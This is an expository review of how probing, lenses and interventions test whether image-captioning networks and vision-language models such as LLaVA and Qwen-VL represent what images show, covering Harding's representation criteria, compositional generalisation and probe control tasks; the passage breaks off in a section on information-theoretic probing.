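# What probing, decoding and intervention reveal about meaning representations in image-captioning networks

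## What is an image-captioning network, and what would count as its representing meaning?

An image-captioning network is a neural network that takes an image and produces a sentence describing it. Researchers began training such networks as single systems in about 2014. Captioning is now mostly done by vision-language models, which are language models that receive image information as extra input and answer in text. Everything the network computes between the pixels and the sentence is a vector, a long list of numbers that one part of the network passes to another. Researchers want to know whether any of these vectors stand for what the image shows, such as a plate or the fact that the plate is white. They have studied this with probes (small models trained to predict a property of the image from the vectors), lenses (methods that turn the vectors into words) and interventions (changes to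 the vectors, made to see what happens to the caption). How much these methods can establish depends on how the network is built and on what "stand for" means.

### Recurrent captioners

The evidence comes from two network designs, and *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) set the pattern for the older one. For one test photograph, the network's candidate captions included "A close up of a sandwich on a plate" and "A white plate topped with a cut in half sandwich". That photograph will be the example throughout.

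The photograph first goes through an image encoder, here a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters over the picture in a series of layers. A layer is one stage of computation: it takes in vectors and passes on new ones. This encoder had already learned to sort photographs into categories, and its last hidden layer, after a further trained map, yields a single vector of 512 numbers. A recurrent neural network then writes the caption word by word. It keeps a hidden state, the vector of numbers it holds at a given moment, and updates that state with every new input:

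$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t)$$

The first input $x$ is the picture's vector, the next is a marker for the start of the sentence, and after that come the words of the caption so far. The function $f$ is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), in which trained gates set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new input to add and how much to pass on. From the result a final layer computes a probability for every word in the dictionary. The chosen word becomes the next input, and the process repeats until the network emits a stop marker. (In practice Vinyals and colleagues kept the 20 best partial sentences at each step instead of committing to one.)

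The LSTM receives the picture only once. "Sandwich" is the tenth word of the second caption, so anything the picture contributes to that word must persist in the LSTM's memory through every earlier update, with help from the words already written. Vinyals and colleagues also tried feeding in the picture at every step, but got worse results because the network overfitted more easily.

Other recurrent captioners take in the image at different points. Tanti (2019), in *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models*, distinguishes four options. The image can set the initial hidden state, serve as the first word (as in *Show and Tell*), accompany every word, or join after the recurrent network, just before the output. In the last arrangement, which Tanti calls "merge", the recurrent hidden state never receives the image, so a probe that finds "sandwich" there is detecting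 information about the preceding words. Another variant, described in the survey *Image Captioning based on Deep Learning Methods* (2019), uses the output of a convolutional layer instead of the single final vector and lets the network weight regions of the image differently for each word.

### The training loss

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a number called the loss. For an image $I$ with a human-written caption of words $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the loss is

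$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, I)$$

At each position, the network uses the image and the preceding words to assign a probability to the next word in the human-written caption. If the caption begins "a white plate" and the network gives "white" a probability of 0.2 after "a", that word adds about 1.6 to the loss. At a probability of 0.8, it would add about 0.2. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) write the loss for vision-language models in the same form, counting only the words of the caption, not those of the user's instruction.

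The formula contains only words and an image, with no term for plates or colours. It does not penalise a network that produces "white" without using the colour of the plate in the image, for instance because most plates in captions are white. Networks with quite different internals can therefore achieve low loss, including, at the extreme, one that retrieves stock sentences for similar pictures.

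### Vision-language models

The newer design replaces the recurrent network with an existing large language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, the model of this kind that interpretability researchers have studied most, usually in its successor version, LLaVA 1.5. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) traces the path of an image through LLaVA.

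The software crops the sandwich photograph to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. The image encoder, CLIP, is a network that learned to match images with their captions. It produces one vector per patch. A connector, a small trained map, then converts each vector into one in the language model's input space. In the larger LLaVA 1.5 model, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), this step expands each vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120. The language model receives the resulting vectors, called visual tokens, in a row, followed by the embedded words of a prompt such as "Describe the image", and processes both in the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, where the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token".

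Inside the language model every position, visual or verbal, has a hidden state at every layer, so one needs two indices to pick one out. Neo and colleagues write the update at position $i$ and layer $l$ as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $a$ is the output of attention, which mixes in information from other positions, and $f$ is the output of a feed-forward step that works on each position separately. Attention at each position uses information only from that position and earlier ones. Since the picture comes before the prompt, the hidden states at its visual tokens are the same whether the user then asks for a caption or asks about the colour of the plate. A final matrix turns the last layer's hidden state at the last position into probabilities for the next word, and the caption grows word by word as before.

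*Show and Tell* represents the whole photograph with one vector of 512 numbers, while the visual tokens of the larger LLaVA 1.5 amount to nearly three million numbers at each layer. These tokens are arranged in a grid, so a researcher can compare what the tokens over the plate contain with what the tokens over the table contain. However, CLIP can pass information between any two patches, so the visual token at one region's position may also carry information from other regions.

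Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, a single matrix, on 595,000 image–caption pairs. Then they trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images, with the encoder still frozen. LLaVA's parts therefore acquired most of their abilities before they were joined. The language model makes up more than 95% of the parameters in the smaller LLaVA 1.5 model that Neo and colleagues examined.

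Recent models vary how image information enters the language model, which makes it harder to interpret what is found at a given layer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that compresses each 2×2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token, and a mechanism called DeepStack that injects further encoder output at several layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar design in IBM's Granite models. If "plate" first becomes decodable at some layer of such a model, the layers below may have computed it, or it may have just arrived from the encoder. By contrast, the 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) takes in raw image patches and has no separate encoder, so any recognition of plates has to happen inside the language model.

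### Which meanings one can test

"Meaning" is too broad to test. A caption can convey a mood or hint at why someone took the photograph, and there are no agreed labels for such things. Vinyals and colleagues gave a narrower standard in passing when they wrote that a description must capture the objects in an image, their attributes and activities, and how they relate to each other. Liu and colleagues generated questions about images to train LLaVA, covering object types, counts, actions, locations and relative positions, and included only questions with definite answers. The same restriction makes sense for research on a network's internals, because researchers need labels to train a probe and a predicted change in the caption to test an intervention.

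For the sandwich photograph, the testable contents are then fairly modest: which objects are present (a plate, a sandwich), what properties they have (the plate is white), how they are related (the sandwich is on the plate), and how many there are. A network that represented only the two objects could not distinguish a sandwich on a plate from a plate on a sandwich. The correct count can depend on the labeller, who may treat a sandwich cut in half as one sandwich or two pieces.

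*Encoded but Unused* (2026) shows what evidence for the first two kinds can look like. It applies the logit lens, which runs the model's final output layer on earlier hidden states, to LLaVA's visual tokens over a plate in an image. The top words were uninformative in the early layers, but from the middle layers onward they were "plate", "white" and "round". This is one example, and it doesn't show whether LLaVA would use this information when writing a caption.

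A hidden state is distinct from what it stands for. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* borrows philosophers' terms, calling the thing inside the network the vehicle and the thing in the world the content. Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for both, so a "plate feature" may be a direction in a vector space or an actual plate.

### Harding's three criteria

In machine learning, "representation" often just means a hidden state, and in that sense every network represents everything it is given. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes a stricter definition, under which the claim that a network represents something can be false. It divides a network at some point into an upstream part, which produces a hidden state $h(s)$ for each input $s$, and a downstream part, which turns that state into the output. Let $D$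 be the task, $h(D)$ the collection of hidden states for all the task's inputs, and $Z$ a property of those inputs, such as the colour of the plate. Then $h(D)$ represents $Z$ if it meets three criteria, called Information, Use and Misrepresentation.

Information requires that $h(D)$ bear information about $Z$. In the formal version, knowing the state must reduce one's uncertainty about the property:

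$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The sandwich photograph cannot meet this criterion alone. One needs many photographs, with plates of many colours, and hidden states that differ systematically between the white ones and the rest. Harding counts the criterion as met when someone can train a probe that predicts the property well on inputs held back from its training.

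This is a weak demand on its own, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. The output of the retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but that information needs a great deal of further processing. The raw pixels of the sandwich photograph likewise contain all the information the photograph provides about the plate. Researchers therefore usually restrict the probe, most often to a linear one, to approximate what the next stage of the network could plausibly extract. The result is then evidence about whether the information is in a usable format, but it leaves open whether anything uses it.

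To use this information, the network must draw on it to perform the task. Suppose a researcher removes only the information about the plate's colour from the hidden states. If the network had been using it, the caption should lose "white" or get the colour wrong, but keep the plate and the sandwich. If "white" remains, the network may have another copy of the information, or the language model may be supplying the usual colour of plates. Removing only the colour is hard because the same vector carries many properties at once, and an edit that damages the whole scene would also spoil the colour word. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same results before and after the edit, but concedes that real experiments will only approximate this.

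The Misrepresentation criterion requires that the state could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property. Suppose the plate in the photograph is pale blue, but the downstream part of the network treats the hidden state as "white", so the caption reads "a white plate". Harding's test is to shift the state towards the true colour and see whether the caption improves. A network with no information about colour fails differently, because it has no representation of colour to correct.

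Information alone cannot supply this notion of error. Baker and colleagues discuss a brain area that responds to faces and, for the sake of argument, to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we consider only correlations, the area carries accurate information about "face or face-like outlet". Its response to an outlet counts as an error only relative to a function, such as recognising other people. A captioner's function is comparatively easy to state, and the human captions in its training data give a standard of correctness, although philosophers still disagree about what determines a state's content.

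Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps close relatives of Information and Use but drops the third criterion, Misrepresentation. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto with correct highways and everything else wrong serves a driver who stays on the highways well, so a mostly inaccurate map can still lead to success. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, because someone who has a map should be able to navigate from any starting point. The first objection seems less damaging for captioning networks, because wrong captions are among the things one most wants to explain. The second suggests an extra test for vision-language models: a state that represents the plate's colour ought to affect both the caption and the answer to "What colour is the plate?". Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, without claiming that they are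 necessary and sufficient. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has since adopted them as its definition of representation, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies them to a network that mislabels an input because it treats two different inputs as the same.

Of the three families of methods, probes and lenses test Information, while interventions test Use. Krojer and colleagues liken lenses to linear probes that need no labelled training data. Because a lens relies on the language model's own vocabulary or internal states, its success also hints that the information is in a format the model could use. An intervention that repairs a wrong caption by correcting a hidden state is also evidence of Misrepresentation.

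All of these methods require access to a model's hidden states, and interventions must also overwrite them. Outside researchers can do this only if the developer has released the model's weights, so the findings concern models such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL and Gemma, not the strongest closed models. Research on open models also tends to use the smaller ones. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), for example, examines Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, while the largest model in that family has 235 billion.

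## Could a network write good captions without representing what the image shows?

Because the training loss scores only words, a captioner could reuse the captions of similar training images. It would match the sandwich photograph to other photographs of lunch and write "a sandwich on a plate" because their captions usually contain those words. Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) proposed in *End-to-end Image Captioning Exploits Multimodal Distributional Similarity* that recurrent captioners work in roughly this way, though they allowed that a network may blend several captions instead of copying one. They called this the distributional similarity hypothesis and contrasted it with "actual image understanding".

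The training data make it plausible that a network could write good captions without representing what the image shows. Most recurrent captioners were trained on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with about five human captions each. *The Role of Image Representations in Vision to Language Tasks* (Madhyastha, Wang and Specia, 2018) cites earlier analyses which found that, for almost 80% of held-out images, the best caption could be copied from the training set.

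### Captions from a list of objects

Their main experiment keeps the language part of the captioner fixed and varies only the vector $v$ that describes the image. An LSTM starts from

$$v' = \sigma(Wv)$$

where $W$ is a trained matrix and $\sigma$ a fixed nonlinear function. Madhyastha and colleagues trained a captioner on 82,783 images for each kind of $v$ and scored its captions for 5,000 test images. The score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption's wording overlaps with human captions of the same image, and gives distinctive phrases more weight. Captions written by people score about 0.85.

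| Image vector | Length | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 300 | 0.07 |
| Last hidden layer of an image encoder | 2,048 | 0.74 |
| The same layer, compressed | 80 | 0.75 |
| Objects present or absent | 80 | 0.75 |
| Object counts | 80 | 0.81 |
| Object counts in a random code | 120 | 0.80 |

The object vectors, called "bags of objects", come from human labels for 80 categories, and on average fewer than three of the 80 numbers are nonzero. For the sandwich photograph, the vector might hold a 1 for "sandwich", a 1 for "dining table" and 78 zeros. "Plate" is not one of the categories, so a network that writes "a sandwich on a plate" from this vector has to fill in both the plate and the "on". Captions written from these object counts still score higher than captions written from the encoder's 2,048 numbers, but the advantage almost disappears when an automatic detector supplies the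 counts (0.75).

The network guessed details that the object names left out. It wrote "a bird is perched on a branch in the sun" from a vector that contained only "bird", and this matched the human captions well. It wrote about a man in a suit from "person" and "tie", although the photograph showed a woman. Good scores on MSCOCO are therefore poor evidence that a captioner represents relations, activities or colours, because the object names are usually enough to guess them. The scores are not evidence against representing objects, because the network used a list of object counts that the researchers supplied, and such a list already represents what the image shows. In *Object Counts! Bringing Explicit Detections Back into Image Captioning* (2018), the same group added the size and position of objects to the counts, and the score rose from 0.81 to 0.85.

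Madhyastha and colleagues found the random code the most surprising. They gave each category $o$ a fixed random vector $\varphi_o$ of 120 numbers and described an image by the sum

$$v = \sum_o n_o \varphi_o$$

where $n_o$ is the number of objects of that category. They concluded that the captioner can separate structure from noise. But there is less noise here than it seems. Eighty random vectors in 120 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so some matrix recovers every count exactly, and $W$ is a matrix that training can adjust. The network received the same information in different coordinates.

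The compression result is similarly ambiguous. Reducing the encoder's vector from 2,048 numbers to 80 did not make the captions worse, so captioning on MSCOCO evidently doesn't need everything the encoder provides. The remaining 80 numbers could represent the main objects or just help the network find similar-looking images.

### Neighbours, clusters and repeated captions

If captioners match images, a new image's caption should resemble those of its nearest training images. *Object Counts!* tested this by comparing a bag-of-objects captioner's captions for test images with its own captions, not the human ones, for the nearest training images. For 2,301 of the 5,000 test images, the nearest training images had exactly the same object counts, so the captions necessarily agreed perfectly, because the network always gives the same output for the same input. For the remaining images, agreement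 was 4.3 out of 10 with neighbours chosen by raw counts and 5.6 with neighbours chosen by the learned vector $v'$. The test therefore shows that similar inputs lead to similar outputs, which one would expect of almost any trained network.

Madhyastha and colleagues also plotted the encoder's image vectors in two dimensions before and after the learned projection. Before the projection, snow scenes lay together whoever was in them. Afterwards, they split into scenes with one person, groups or dogs. Such plots can distort distances, and these are selected examples, but they fit a representation of content at least as well as matching, because the projection had reorganised the images around things that captions mention.

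The captions were repetitive. Over 40,504 images, only about 29% of the generated captions were unique, compared with 99.4% of those written by people. It is less clear whether the networks copied captions from their training data. *The Role of Image Representations* cites reports that only 30–50% of generated captions were new, whereas Tanti found none of the captions from four architectures in the training data, which is surprising for captions as plain as "a bird standing on top of a body of water". A network that recognised a great deal would also repeat itself if it always chose the safest sentence.

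Finally, the captioners did badly on Flickr30k, which has somewhat different images and longer captions. The CIDEr score fell from 0.74 to 0.29, and two stronger captioners reached only 0.35 and 0.34. Madhyastha and colleagues note that just 8.6% of the words in the Flickr30k test set were missing from the training vocabulary. But CIDEr compares wording, so even a network that recognised everything would lose points if it described the images in MSCOCO's style.

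### Unseen combinations

If the hypothesis is right and the captioner places each photograph near similar ones, the photograph's position in that space is a hidden state that carries information about its content and determines the caption. The position can also be wrong, as when a photograph of a woman in a tie is placed among photographs of men in suits. It could therefore meet all three of Harding's criteria, and matching would then be one way of representing what the image shows.

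Researchers still dispute whether the network can recombine what it represents. A network might treat "black cat on a sofa" as one familiar kind of scene, or it might have separate states for "black" and "cat" that it can combine even if it has never encountered a black cat. Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning*. They chose 24 pairs, such as "black cat", "small plane" and "eat horse" (a horse eating), and removed from the training data every image whose captions contained one of them. The single words remained in other captions. They then had each captioner write five captions for every test image that showed a removed pair, and counted the images for which at least one caption contained the pair.

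Two recurrent captioners correctly described combinations missing from their training data, such as a cat and its colour, for 3.0% and 6.5% of images. The better one reached 33.3% when its training data included these pairs, so the low scores don't just reflect how rarely people mention a cat's colour. This is the strongest evidence for the sceptical view, because it shows that the networks depended heavily on combinations in their training data.

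Nikolaus and colleagues attribute the failure to the language part, which gives unfamiliar word combinations a low probability. They also tested a ranking model, which puts images and captions in a shared space and picks the captions nearest to an image. It scored 46.3% when the pairs were missing from training and 47.0% when they were present. This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the model only had to pick out an image's own captions among those of 1,000 other images. If a caption mentioned a black cat on a sofa, the model could match it to the image by the sofa alone.

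When the captioners made errors, they usually named the object correctly but left out the adjective or chose one for a different property, for example "white and green airplane" instead of "small plane". A network that simply copied would more likely have borrowed a wrong adjective from the nearest neighbours. These networks seem to have recognised more than they could put into an unfamiliar phrase.

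### How much the image influences each word

There is a more extreme possibility, that the network hardly uses the image and continues sentences by habit. Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018), in *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators*, measured this for the four recurrent architectures described earlier. In their sensitivity analysis, they calculated how much the probability of the next word $w_t$ would change if each of the $d$ numbers in the image vector $v$ changed slightly:

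$$s_t = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial p(w_t)}{\partial v_i}\right|$$

In nine-word captions, sensitivity to the image peaked at the second and ninth words, which were nouns in 77% and 89% of cases. It was lower at the ninth word than at the second in every architecture, although the ninth was more often a noun. Sensitivity to the preceding word was about ten times higher, but this comparison needs care because the size of a gradient depends on the scale of the input. Tanti later traced part of one architecture's high sensitivity to the rescaling of its image vectors.

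Their second test replaces the image with a very different one, called a foil, while keeping the words of the caption so far. It adapts a measure from Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, who removed single words from a sentence to see how far the network's final state moved. Tanti and colleagues compared the network's internal vectors for the real and the foil image:

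$$1 - \cos(h_{\text{real}}, h_{\text{foil}})$$

In the merge architecture, which adds the image after the recurrent network, this distance stayed fairly constant through the caption. It fell in the other three, which must store the image and a growing number of words in the same hidden state. In Tanti's later experiments on three datasets, the fall was steepest when the image set the initial hidden state. Next-word probabilities differed less between architectures. But by the last noun, the image had more influence in the two architectures that supply it at every step than in the two that supply it once.

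Greater influence from the image did not mean better captions. Five annotators judged 34% of captions accurate for the initial-state design and 28% for merge, compared with 87% for human captions. In short captions, the early words may already contain most of what the network needs from the image. For example, if the caption so far is "a white plate topped with a", the network can still get the plate from the words without the photograph. The foil test therefore understates the image's total contribution.

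These results rule out captions written purely by habit, at least for nouns. They don't show whether a network is matching or representing recombinable content, because a matching network would also change its words when given another image. Finer tests keep the image and change one word of the caption. The FOIL-COCO dataset (Shekhar and colleagues, 2017) does this, and Tanti reports that captioners could not tell its incorrect captions from correct ones better than chance. In a similar test by Hodosh and Hockenmaier (2016), a captioner did little better than chance at choosing between "a man at a podium" and "a woman at a podium". These failures suggest a coarse representation, but the language part could also cause them if the wrong word is the more common one.

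### Removing, swapping and recombining in current models

All the captioners above are recurrent networks from before 2020, most of them trained on MSCOCO alone. Vision-language models have been trained on far more text, so they are better at guessing what an image shows as well as at recognising it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested such models without the image. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details of the missing image in over 60% of cases on average. Four such models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks. Most of these tests are question answering, where the question contains hints that "Describe the image" does not. The results show that models can produce a detailed, plausible description without an image, but not that they ignore an image when they have one.

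Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for the same behaviour with the image present. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if it stayed nearly the same when they removed the image, and trained linear probes to detect such answers from hidden states. On matched pairs from three benchmarks, the probes were right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B, where chance was 50%. The label is only a proxy, since a model may use the image and still give the answer it would have given without it. Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that some of these answers come from language habits and others from false visual content inside the model, but they have not yet tested this distinction by intervention.

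When newer models write descriptions, they show a decline similar to the one Tanti and colleagues measured. *CRoPS* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing object hallucination, compares a model's next-word probabilities with and without the visual tokens. The difference shrinks as the description gets longer. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025) reports that the share of attention on the image also falls as a model writes a detailed caption. This is weaker evidence, because the number of visual tokens stays fixed while the text grows, so we should expect their share to fall to some extent.

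An experiment by Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, helps explain such declines. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects of a given colour in artificial scenes, reasoning in words first. Partway through, they replaced the model's stored states for the image with those from another scene. Swapping the states before the model had written down the relevant colours moved its answers towards the other scene's count. Swapping them afterwards had much less effect, presumably because the model could count from its own text. This goes further than the older foil tests because the answers moved towards specific content in the new image, although the task was counting rather than captioning.

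Language habits can still override the image. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) asked models to fill a blank in a caption, then reworded the caption without changing its meaning. In one example, a woman holds a mushroom "up to her ___", where "her" refers to a girl smelling it, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered "nose". When the wording changed to "in front of her ___" and the image stayed the same, the probability of "nose" from the text alone fell from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model gave the correct answer, "face". This is one of ten chosen cases in the paper, so it shows that the effect exists but not how often it occurs.

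Unusual combinations also remain harder. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how much more often two words appear together in the training data than their separate frequencies would predict. They then edited photographs to contain common and uncommon pairs of objects, and found that accuracy rose with this measure (a correlation of 0.75). *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested pairs that never occurred together in training, and found that CLIP's success in matching such images with text depends predictably on how often each object occurred separately. This result would be expected if CLIP represents the objects separately and can combine them, but it concerns the encoder, not the finished caption. Repeating the test of Nikolaus and colleagues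 on a current model's captions would require knowing which pairs were missing from its training data, which developers seldom release.

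## What can a probe read from the hidden states, and when does its success tell us about the network?

A captioner may recognise more than it writes, as when one described the small plane as "white and green airplane". A probe reads the hidden state directly. If the probe succeeds on new images, the network meets Harding's Information criterion. But a probe is a trained model, and its success can come from its own training, from regularities in the photographs or from the words of the prompt. Researchers have to rule these out before they attribute the success to the network.

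### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether LLaVA's hidden states encode the colour of a plate. We choose a set of possible answers, say eight colours, and collect a few thousand photographs that people have labelled with the plate's colour. We run LLaVA on each photograph and save the hidden state at a chosen layer $l$ and position $i$, such as a visual token over the plate.

The photographs then go into separate training and test sets, and all patches from one photograph must stay in the same set. Neighbouring patches have similar states, so if they were split between the sets, the probe could score well by recognising the photograph. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, used 80% of their images for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They kept all questions about an image and all blurred or noisy versions of it in the same group.

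The usual probe is linear:

$$p(y \mid h_i^l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i^l + b)$$

Each row of $W$ belongs to one colour and holds a weight for every number in the state. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, then adds the products and a constant from $b$ to get that colour's score. The softmax turns the eight scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, to raise the probability of the labelled colour. With eight colours and states of 5,120 numbers, as in the larger LLaVA 1.5, $W$ has 40,960 weights, well over the number of photographs, so only accuracy on the test set is informative. Some researchers instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, which can learn patterns that no weighted sum captures.

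The last step is to compare the accuracy with a baseline. If 70% of the plates are white, a probe that always answers "white" is right 70% of the time. We repeat the procedure for other layers and positions to find out where in the network a property becomes readable. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained one probe per layer for all visual tokens together and a separate one for each word of the question.

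### Results in image-and-text models

In *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties*, Dahlgren Lindström, Bensch and colleagues (2021) extended probing from text to pairs of images and captions. They studied three retrieval models, which match images with captions rather than writing captions. Each model turns an image into one vector of 1,024 numbers and a caption into another, placing matching images and captions close together in a shared space.

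The probes had three tasks, all based on MSCOCO. The first was to name the object category in photographs that contained only one of the 80 categories. The second was to estimate the number of objects in a photograph, in six ranges from 0–5 to 30 or more. The third was to detect altered captions. The researchers replaced the grammatical head of half the captions with another word, changing "a child holding a flowered umbrella" to "a checker holding a flowered umbrella", for example. The table gives the accuracy of the MLP probes, in per cent, as a range across the three models.

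| Input to the probe | Object category | Number of objects | Altered caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the commonest answer) | not reported | 60.5 | 50.2 |
| Image vector | 75–80 | 65–67 | 50–53 |
| Caption vector | 83–86 | 63 | 73–76 |
| Both, joined end to end | 90–91 | 66–68 | 73–78 |

Image and caption vectors complemented each other best in naming the object. The counting probes barely beat always answering "0–5", and they seldom recognised the ranges between 18 and 29. The labels partly explain this, because the same photograph can be counted as dozens of sheep or a single herd. Adding the image raised accuracy on the altered captions by at most 1.3 points, so the probes evidently detected odd wording and hardly compared the caption with the picture.

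Fedzechkina and colleagues probed three vision-language models released between 2023 and 2025: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. They asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" about CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple solids, and probed the hidden states from which the model computes the first word of its answer. At Qwen3-VL's best layer, linear probes identified the colour of the object in question with 85% accuracy (chance is 12%), its material with 84% and its size with 89% (chance is 50% for both). The probes could also read things the question didn't mention, such as the number of other objects, which they estimated with an average error of 0.6 (2.0 for the baseline).

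Accuracy on two-way choices about the properties of the other objects ranged from 56% to 87%, depending on the property and the model, so Fedzechkina and colleagues are generous in describing nearly all of these results as close to ceiling. On MSCOCO photographs, the probes detected people with 93–94% accuracy when the question was about something else.

Yoshida and colleagues probed Qwen3-VL-8B layer by layer, using diagrams of five lettered shapes joined by arrows. They trained linear probes on random layouts and tested them on new ones. In the image encoder, accuracy for the colour or shape of node A rose with depth, and the most accurate probes read patches close to node A. Accuracy for counts also rose, but those probes worked on almost every patch, including patches of empty background. Accuracy for properties of the arrow between two nodes stayed near chance throughout the encoder.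 A probe that reads one state at a time may be unsuited to detecting a property that involves two nodes.

The language model's visual tokens gave nearly the same accuracy at its first layer as the encoder's last layer had, and the figures changed little from there on. At the words of the question, however, accuracy jumped at the word that names the node. This makes sense, because the states at the visual tokens cannot depend on the question that follows them, so the model can only single out node A once it has read "A". (The probes could even read some facts that the model got wrong when asked.)

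These layer curves show the best position at each layer, but the chance line beside them is for a single position. With 200 test diagrams and two possible answers, guessing would give accuracies with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points around 50%, and the best of a few hundred independent sets of guesses would score near 60%. The results for arrows are therefore weaker than they look, but those for node colours are far too high to be luck.

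### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe reveals structure in the network or has "just learned the task". They worked with ELMo, a recurrent language model, and with probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For comparison they invented a control task. Every word in the vocabulary received one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it wherever it occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No knowledge of English helps with this. The probe has to recognise each word from its hidden state and memorise the tag. They then defined

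$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its advantage was almost entirely in memorising the random tags. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

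A control task must give each word one random label, shared by all its occurrences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". If every occurrence of "dog" had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of held-out occurrences, and every probe would look selective.

In an image version with invented numbers, equal numbers of patches come from 20 kinds of object, ten of them animals (dogs, zebras) and ten not (buses, chairs). A probe separates animal patches from the others with 95% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The same 20 kinds are then split into two arbitrary groups of ten, perhaps with dogs and buses in one and zebras and chairs in the other. A new probe of the same form, trained on the same states, learns this split with 88% accuracy, so the selectivity, the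 difference between the two accuracies, is 7 points.

The states do contain information about animals. A probe can put dogs with buses and zebras with chairs only if the states distinguish these kinds, so the 88% is evidence that they do. The 95% doesn't show that the network groups animals together, because the probe could have learned the ten animals one by one. Even a linear probe can do that. Twenty average states in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly independent, and then for any split of them there is a $W$ that produces it. Only the variation among patches of the same kind causes errors.

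A better test of the grouping is to leave some kinds out of the training data and test the probe on them. If the split is arbitrary, the probe can do no better than chance on these kinds. If the animal probe were still 90% accurate on zebras and bears after training on other animals, the states for different animals would have to share some information, though it might be about fur or grass rather than about being an animal.

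The example also shows that accuracy on the control task does not measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the probe its other tests had shown to be the most selective was the least selective by Hewitt and Liang's measure. The probe got 74.5% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.8 points less than on real ones. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels is independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers suggests that the representation does affect it. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), probably because word identity is easier to read from the layer closer to the words.

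Sometimes a dataset contains a control by accident. In the altered-caption task, an image vector cannot reveal whether someone has changed the caption, yet the MLP scored 53.3% on one model's image vectors. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe had learned something other than the task. They also suggest that the MLP may have learned the task itself when it named the object category from the language model GPT-2's caption vectors 81.1% of the time, compared with 13.7% for a linear probe. But the MLP succeeded on new captions, which it could not have done if the vectors lacked the information. The gap between the two probes therefore reflects the format of the information, and whether format should matter is disputed separately.

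### Information and ease of reading

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a representation and learning the task. For them, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a property $Z$ and a state $h$, the same quantity that appears in Harding's Information criterion. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on it:

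$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - H_q(Z \mid h)$$

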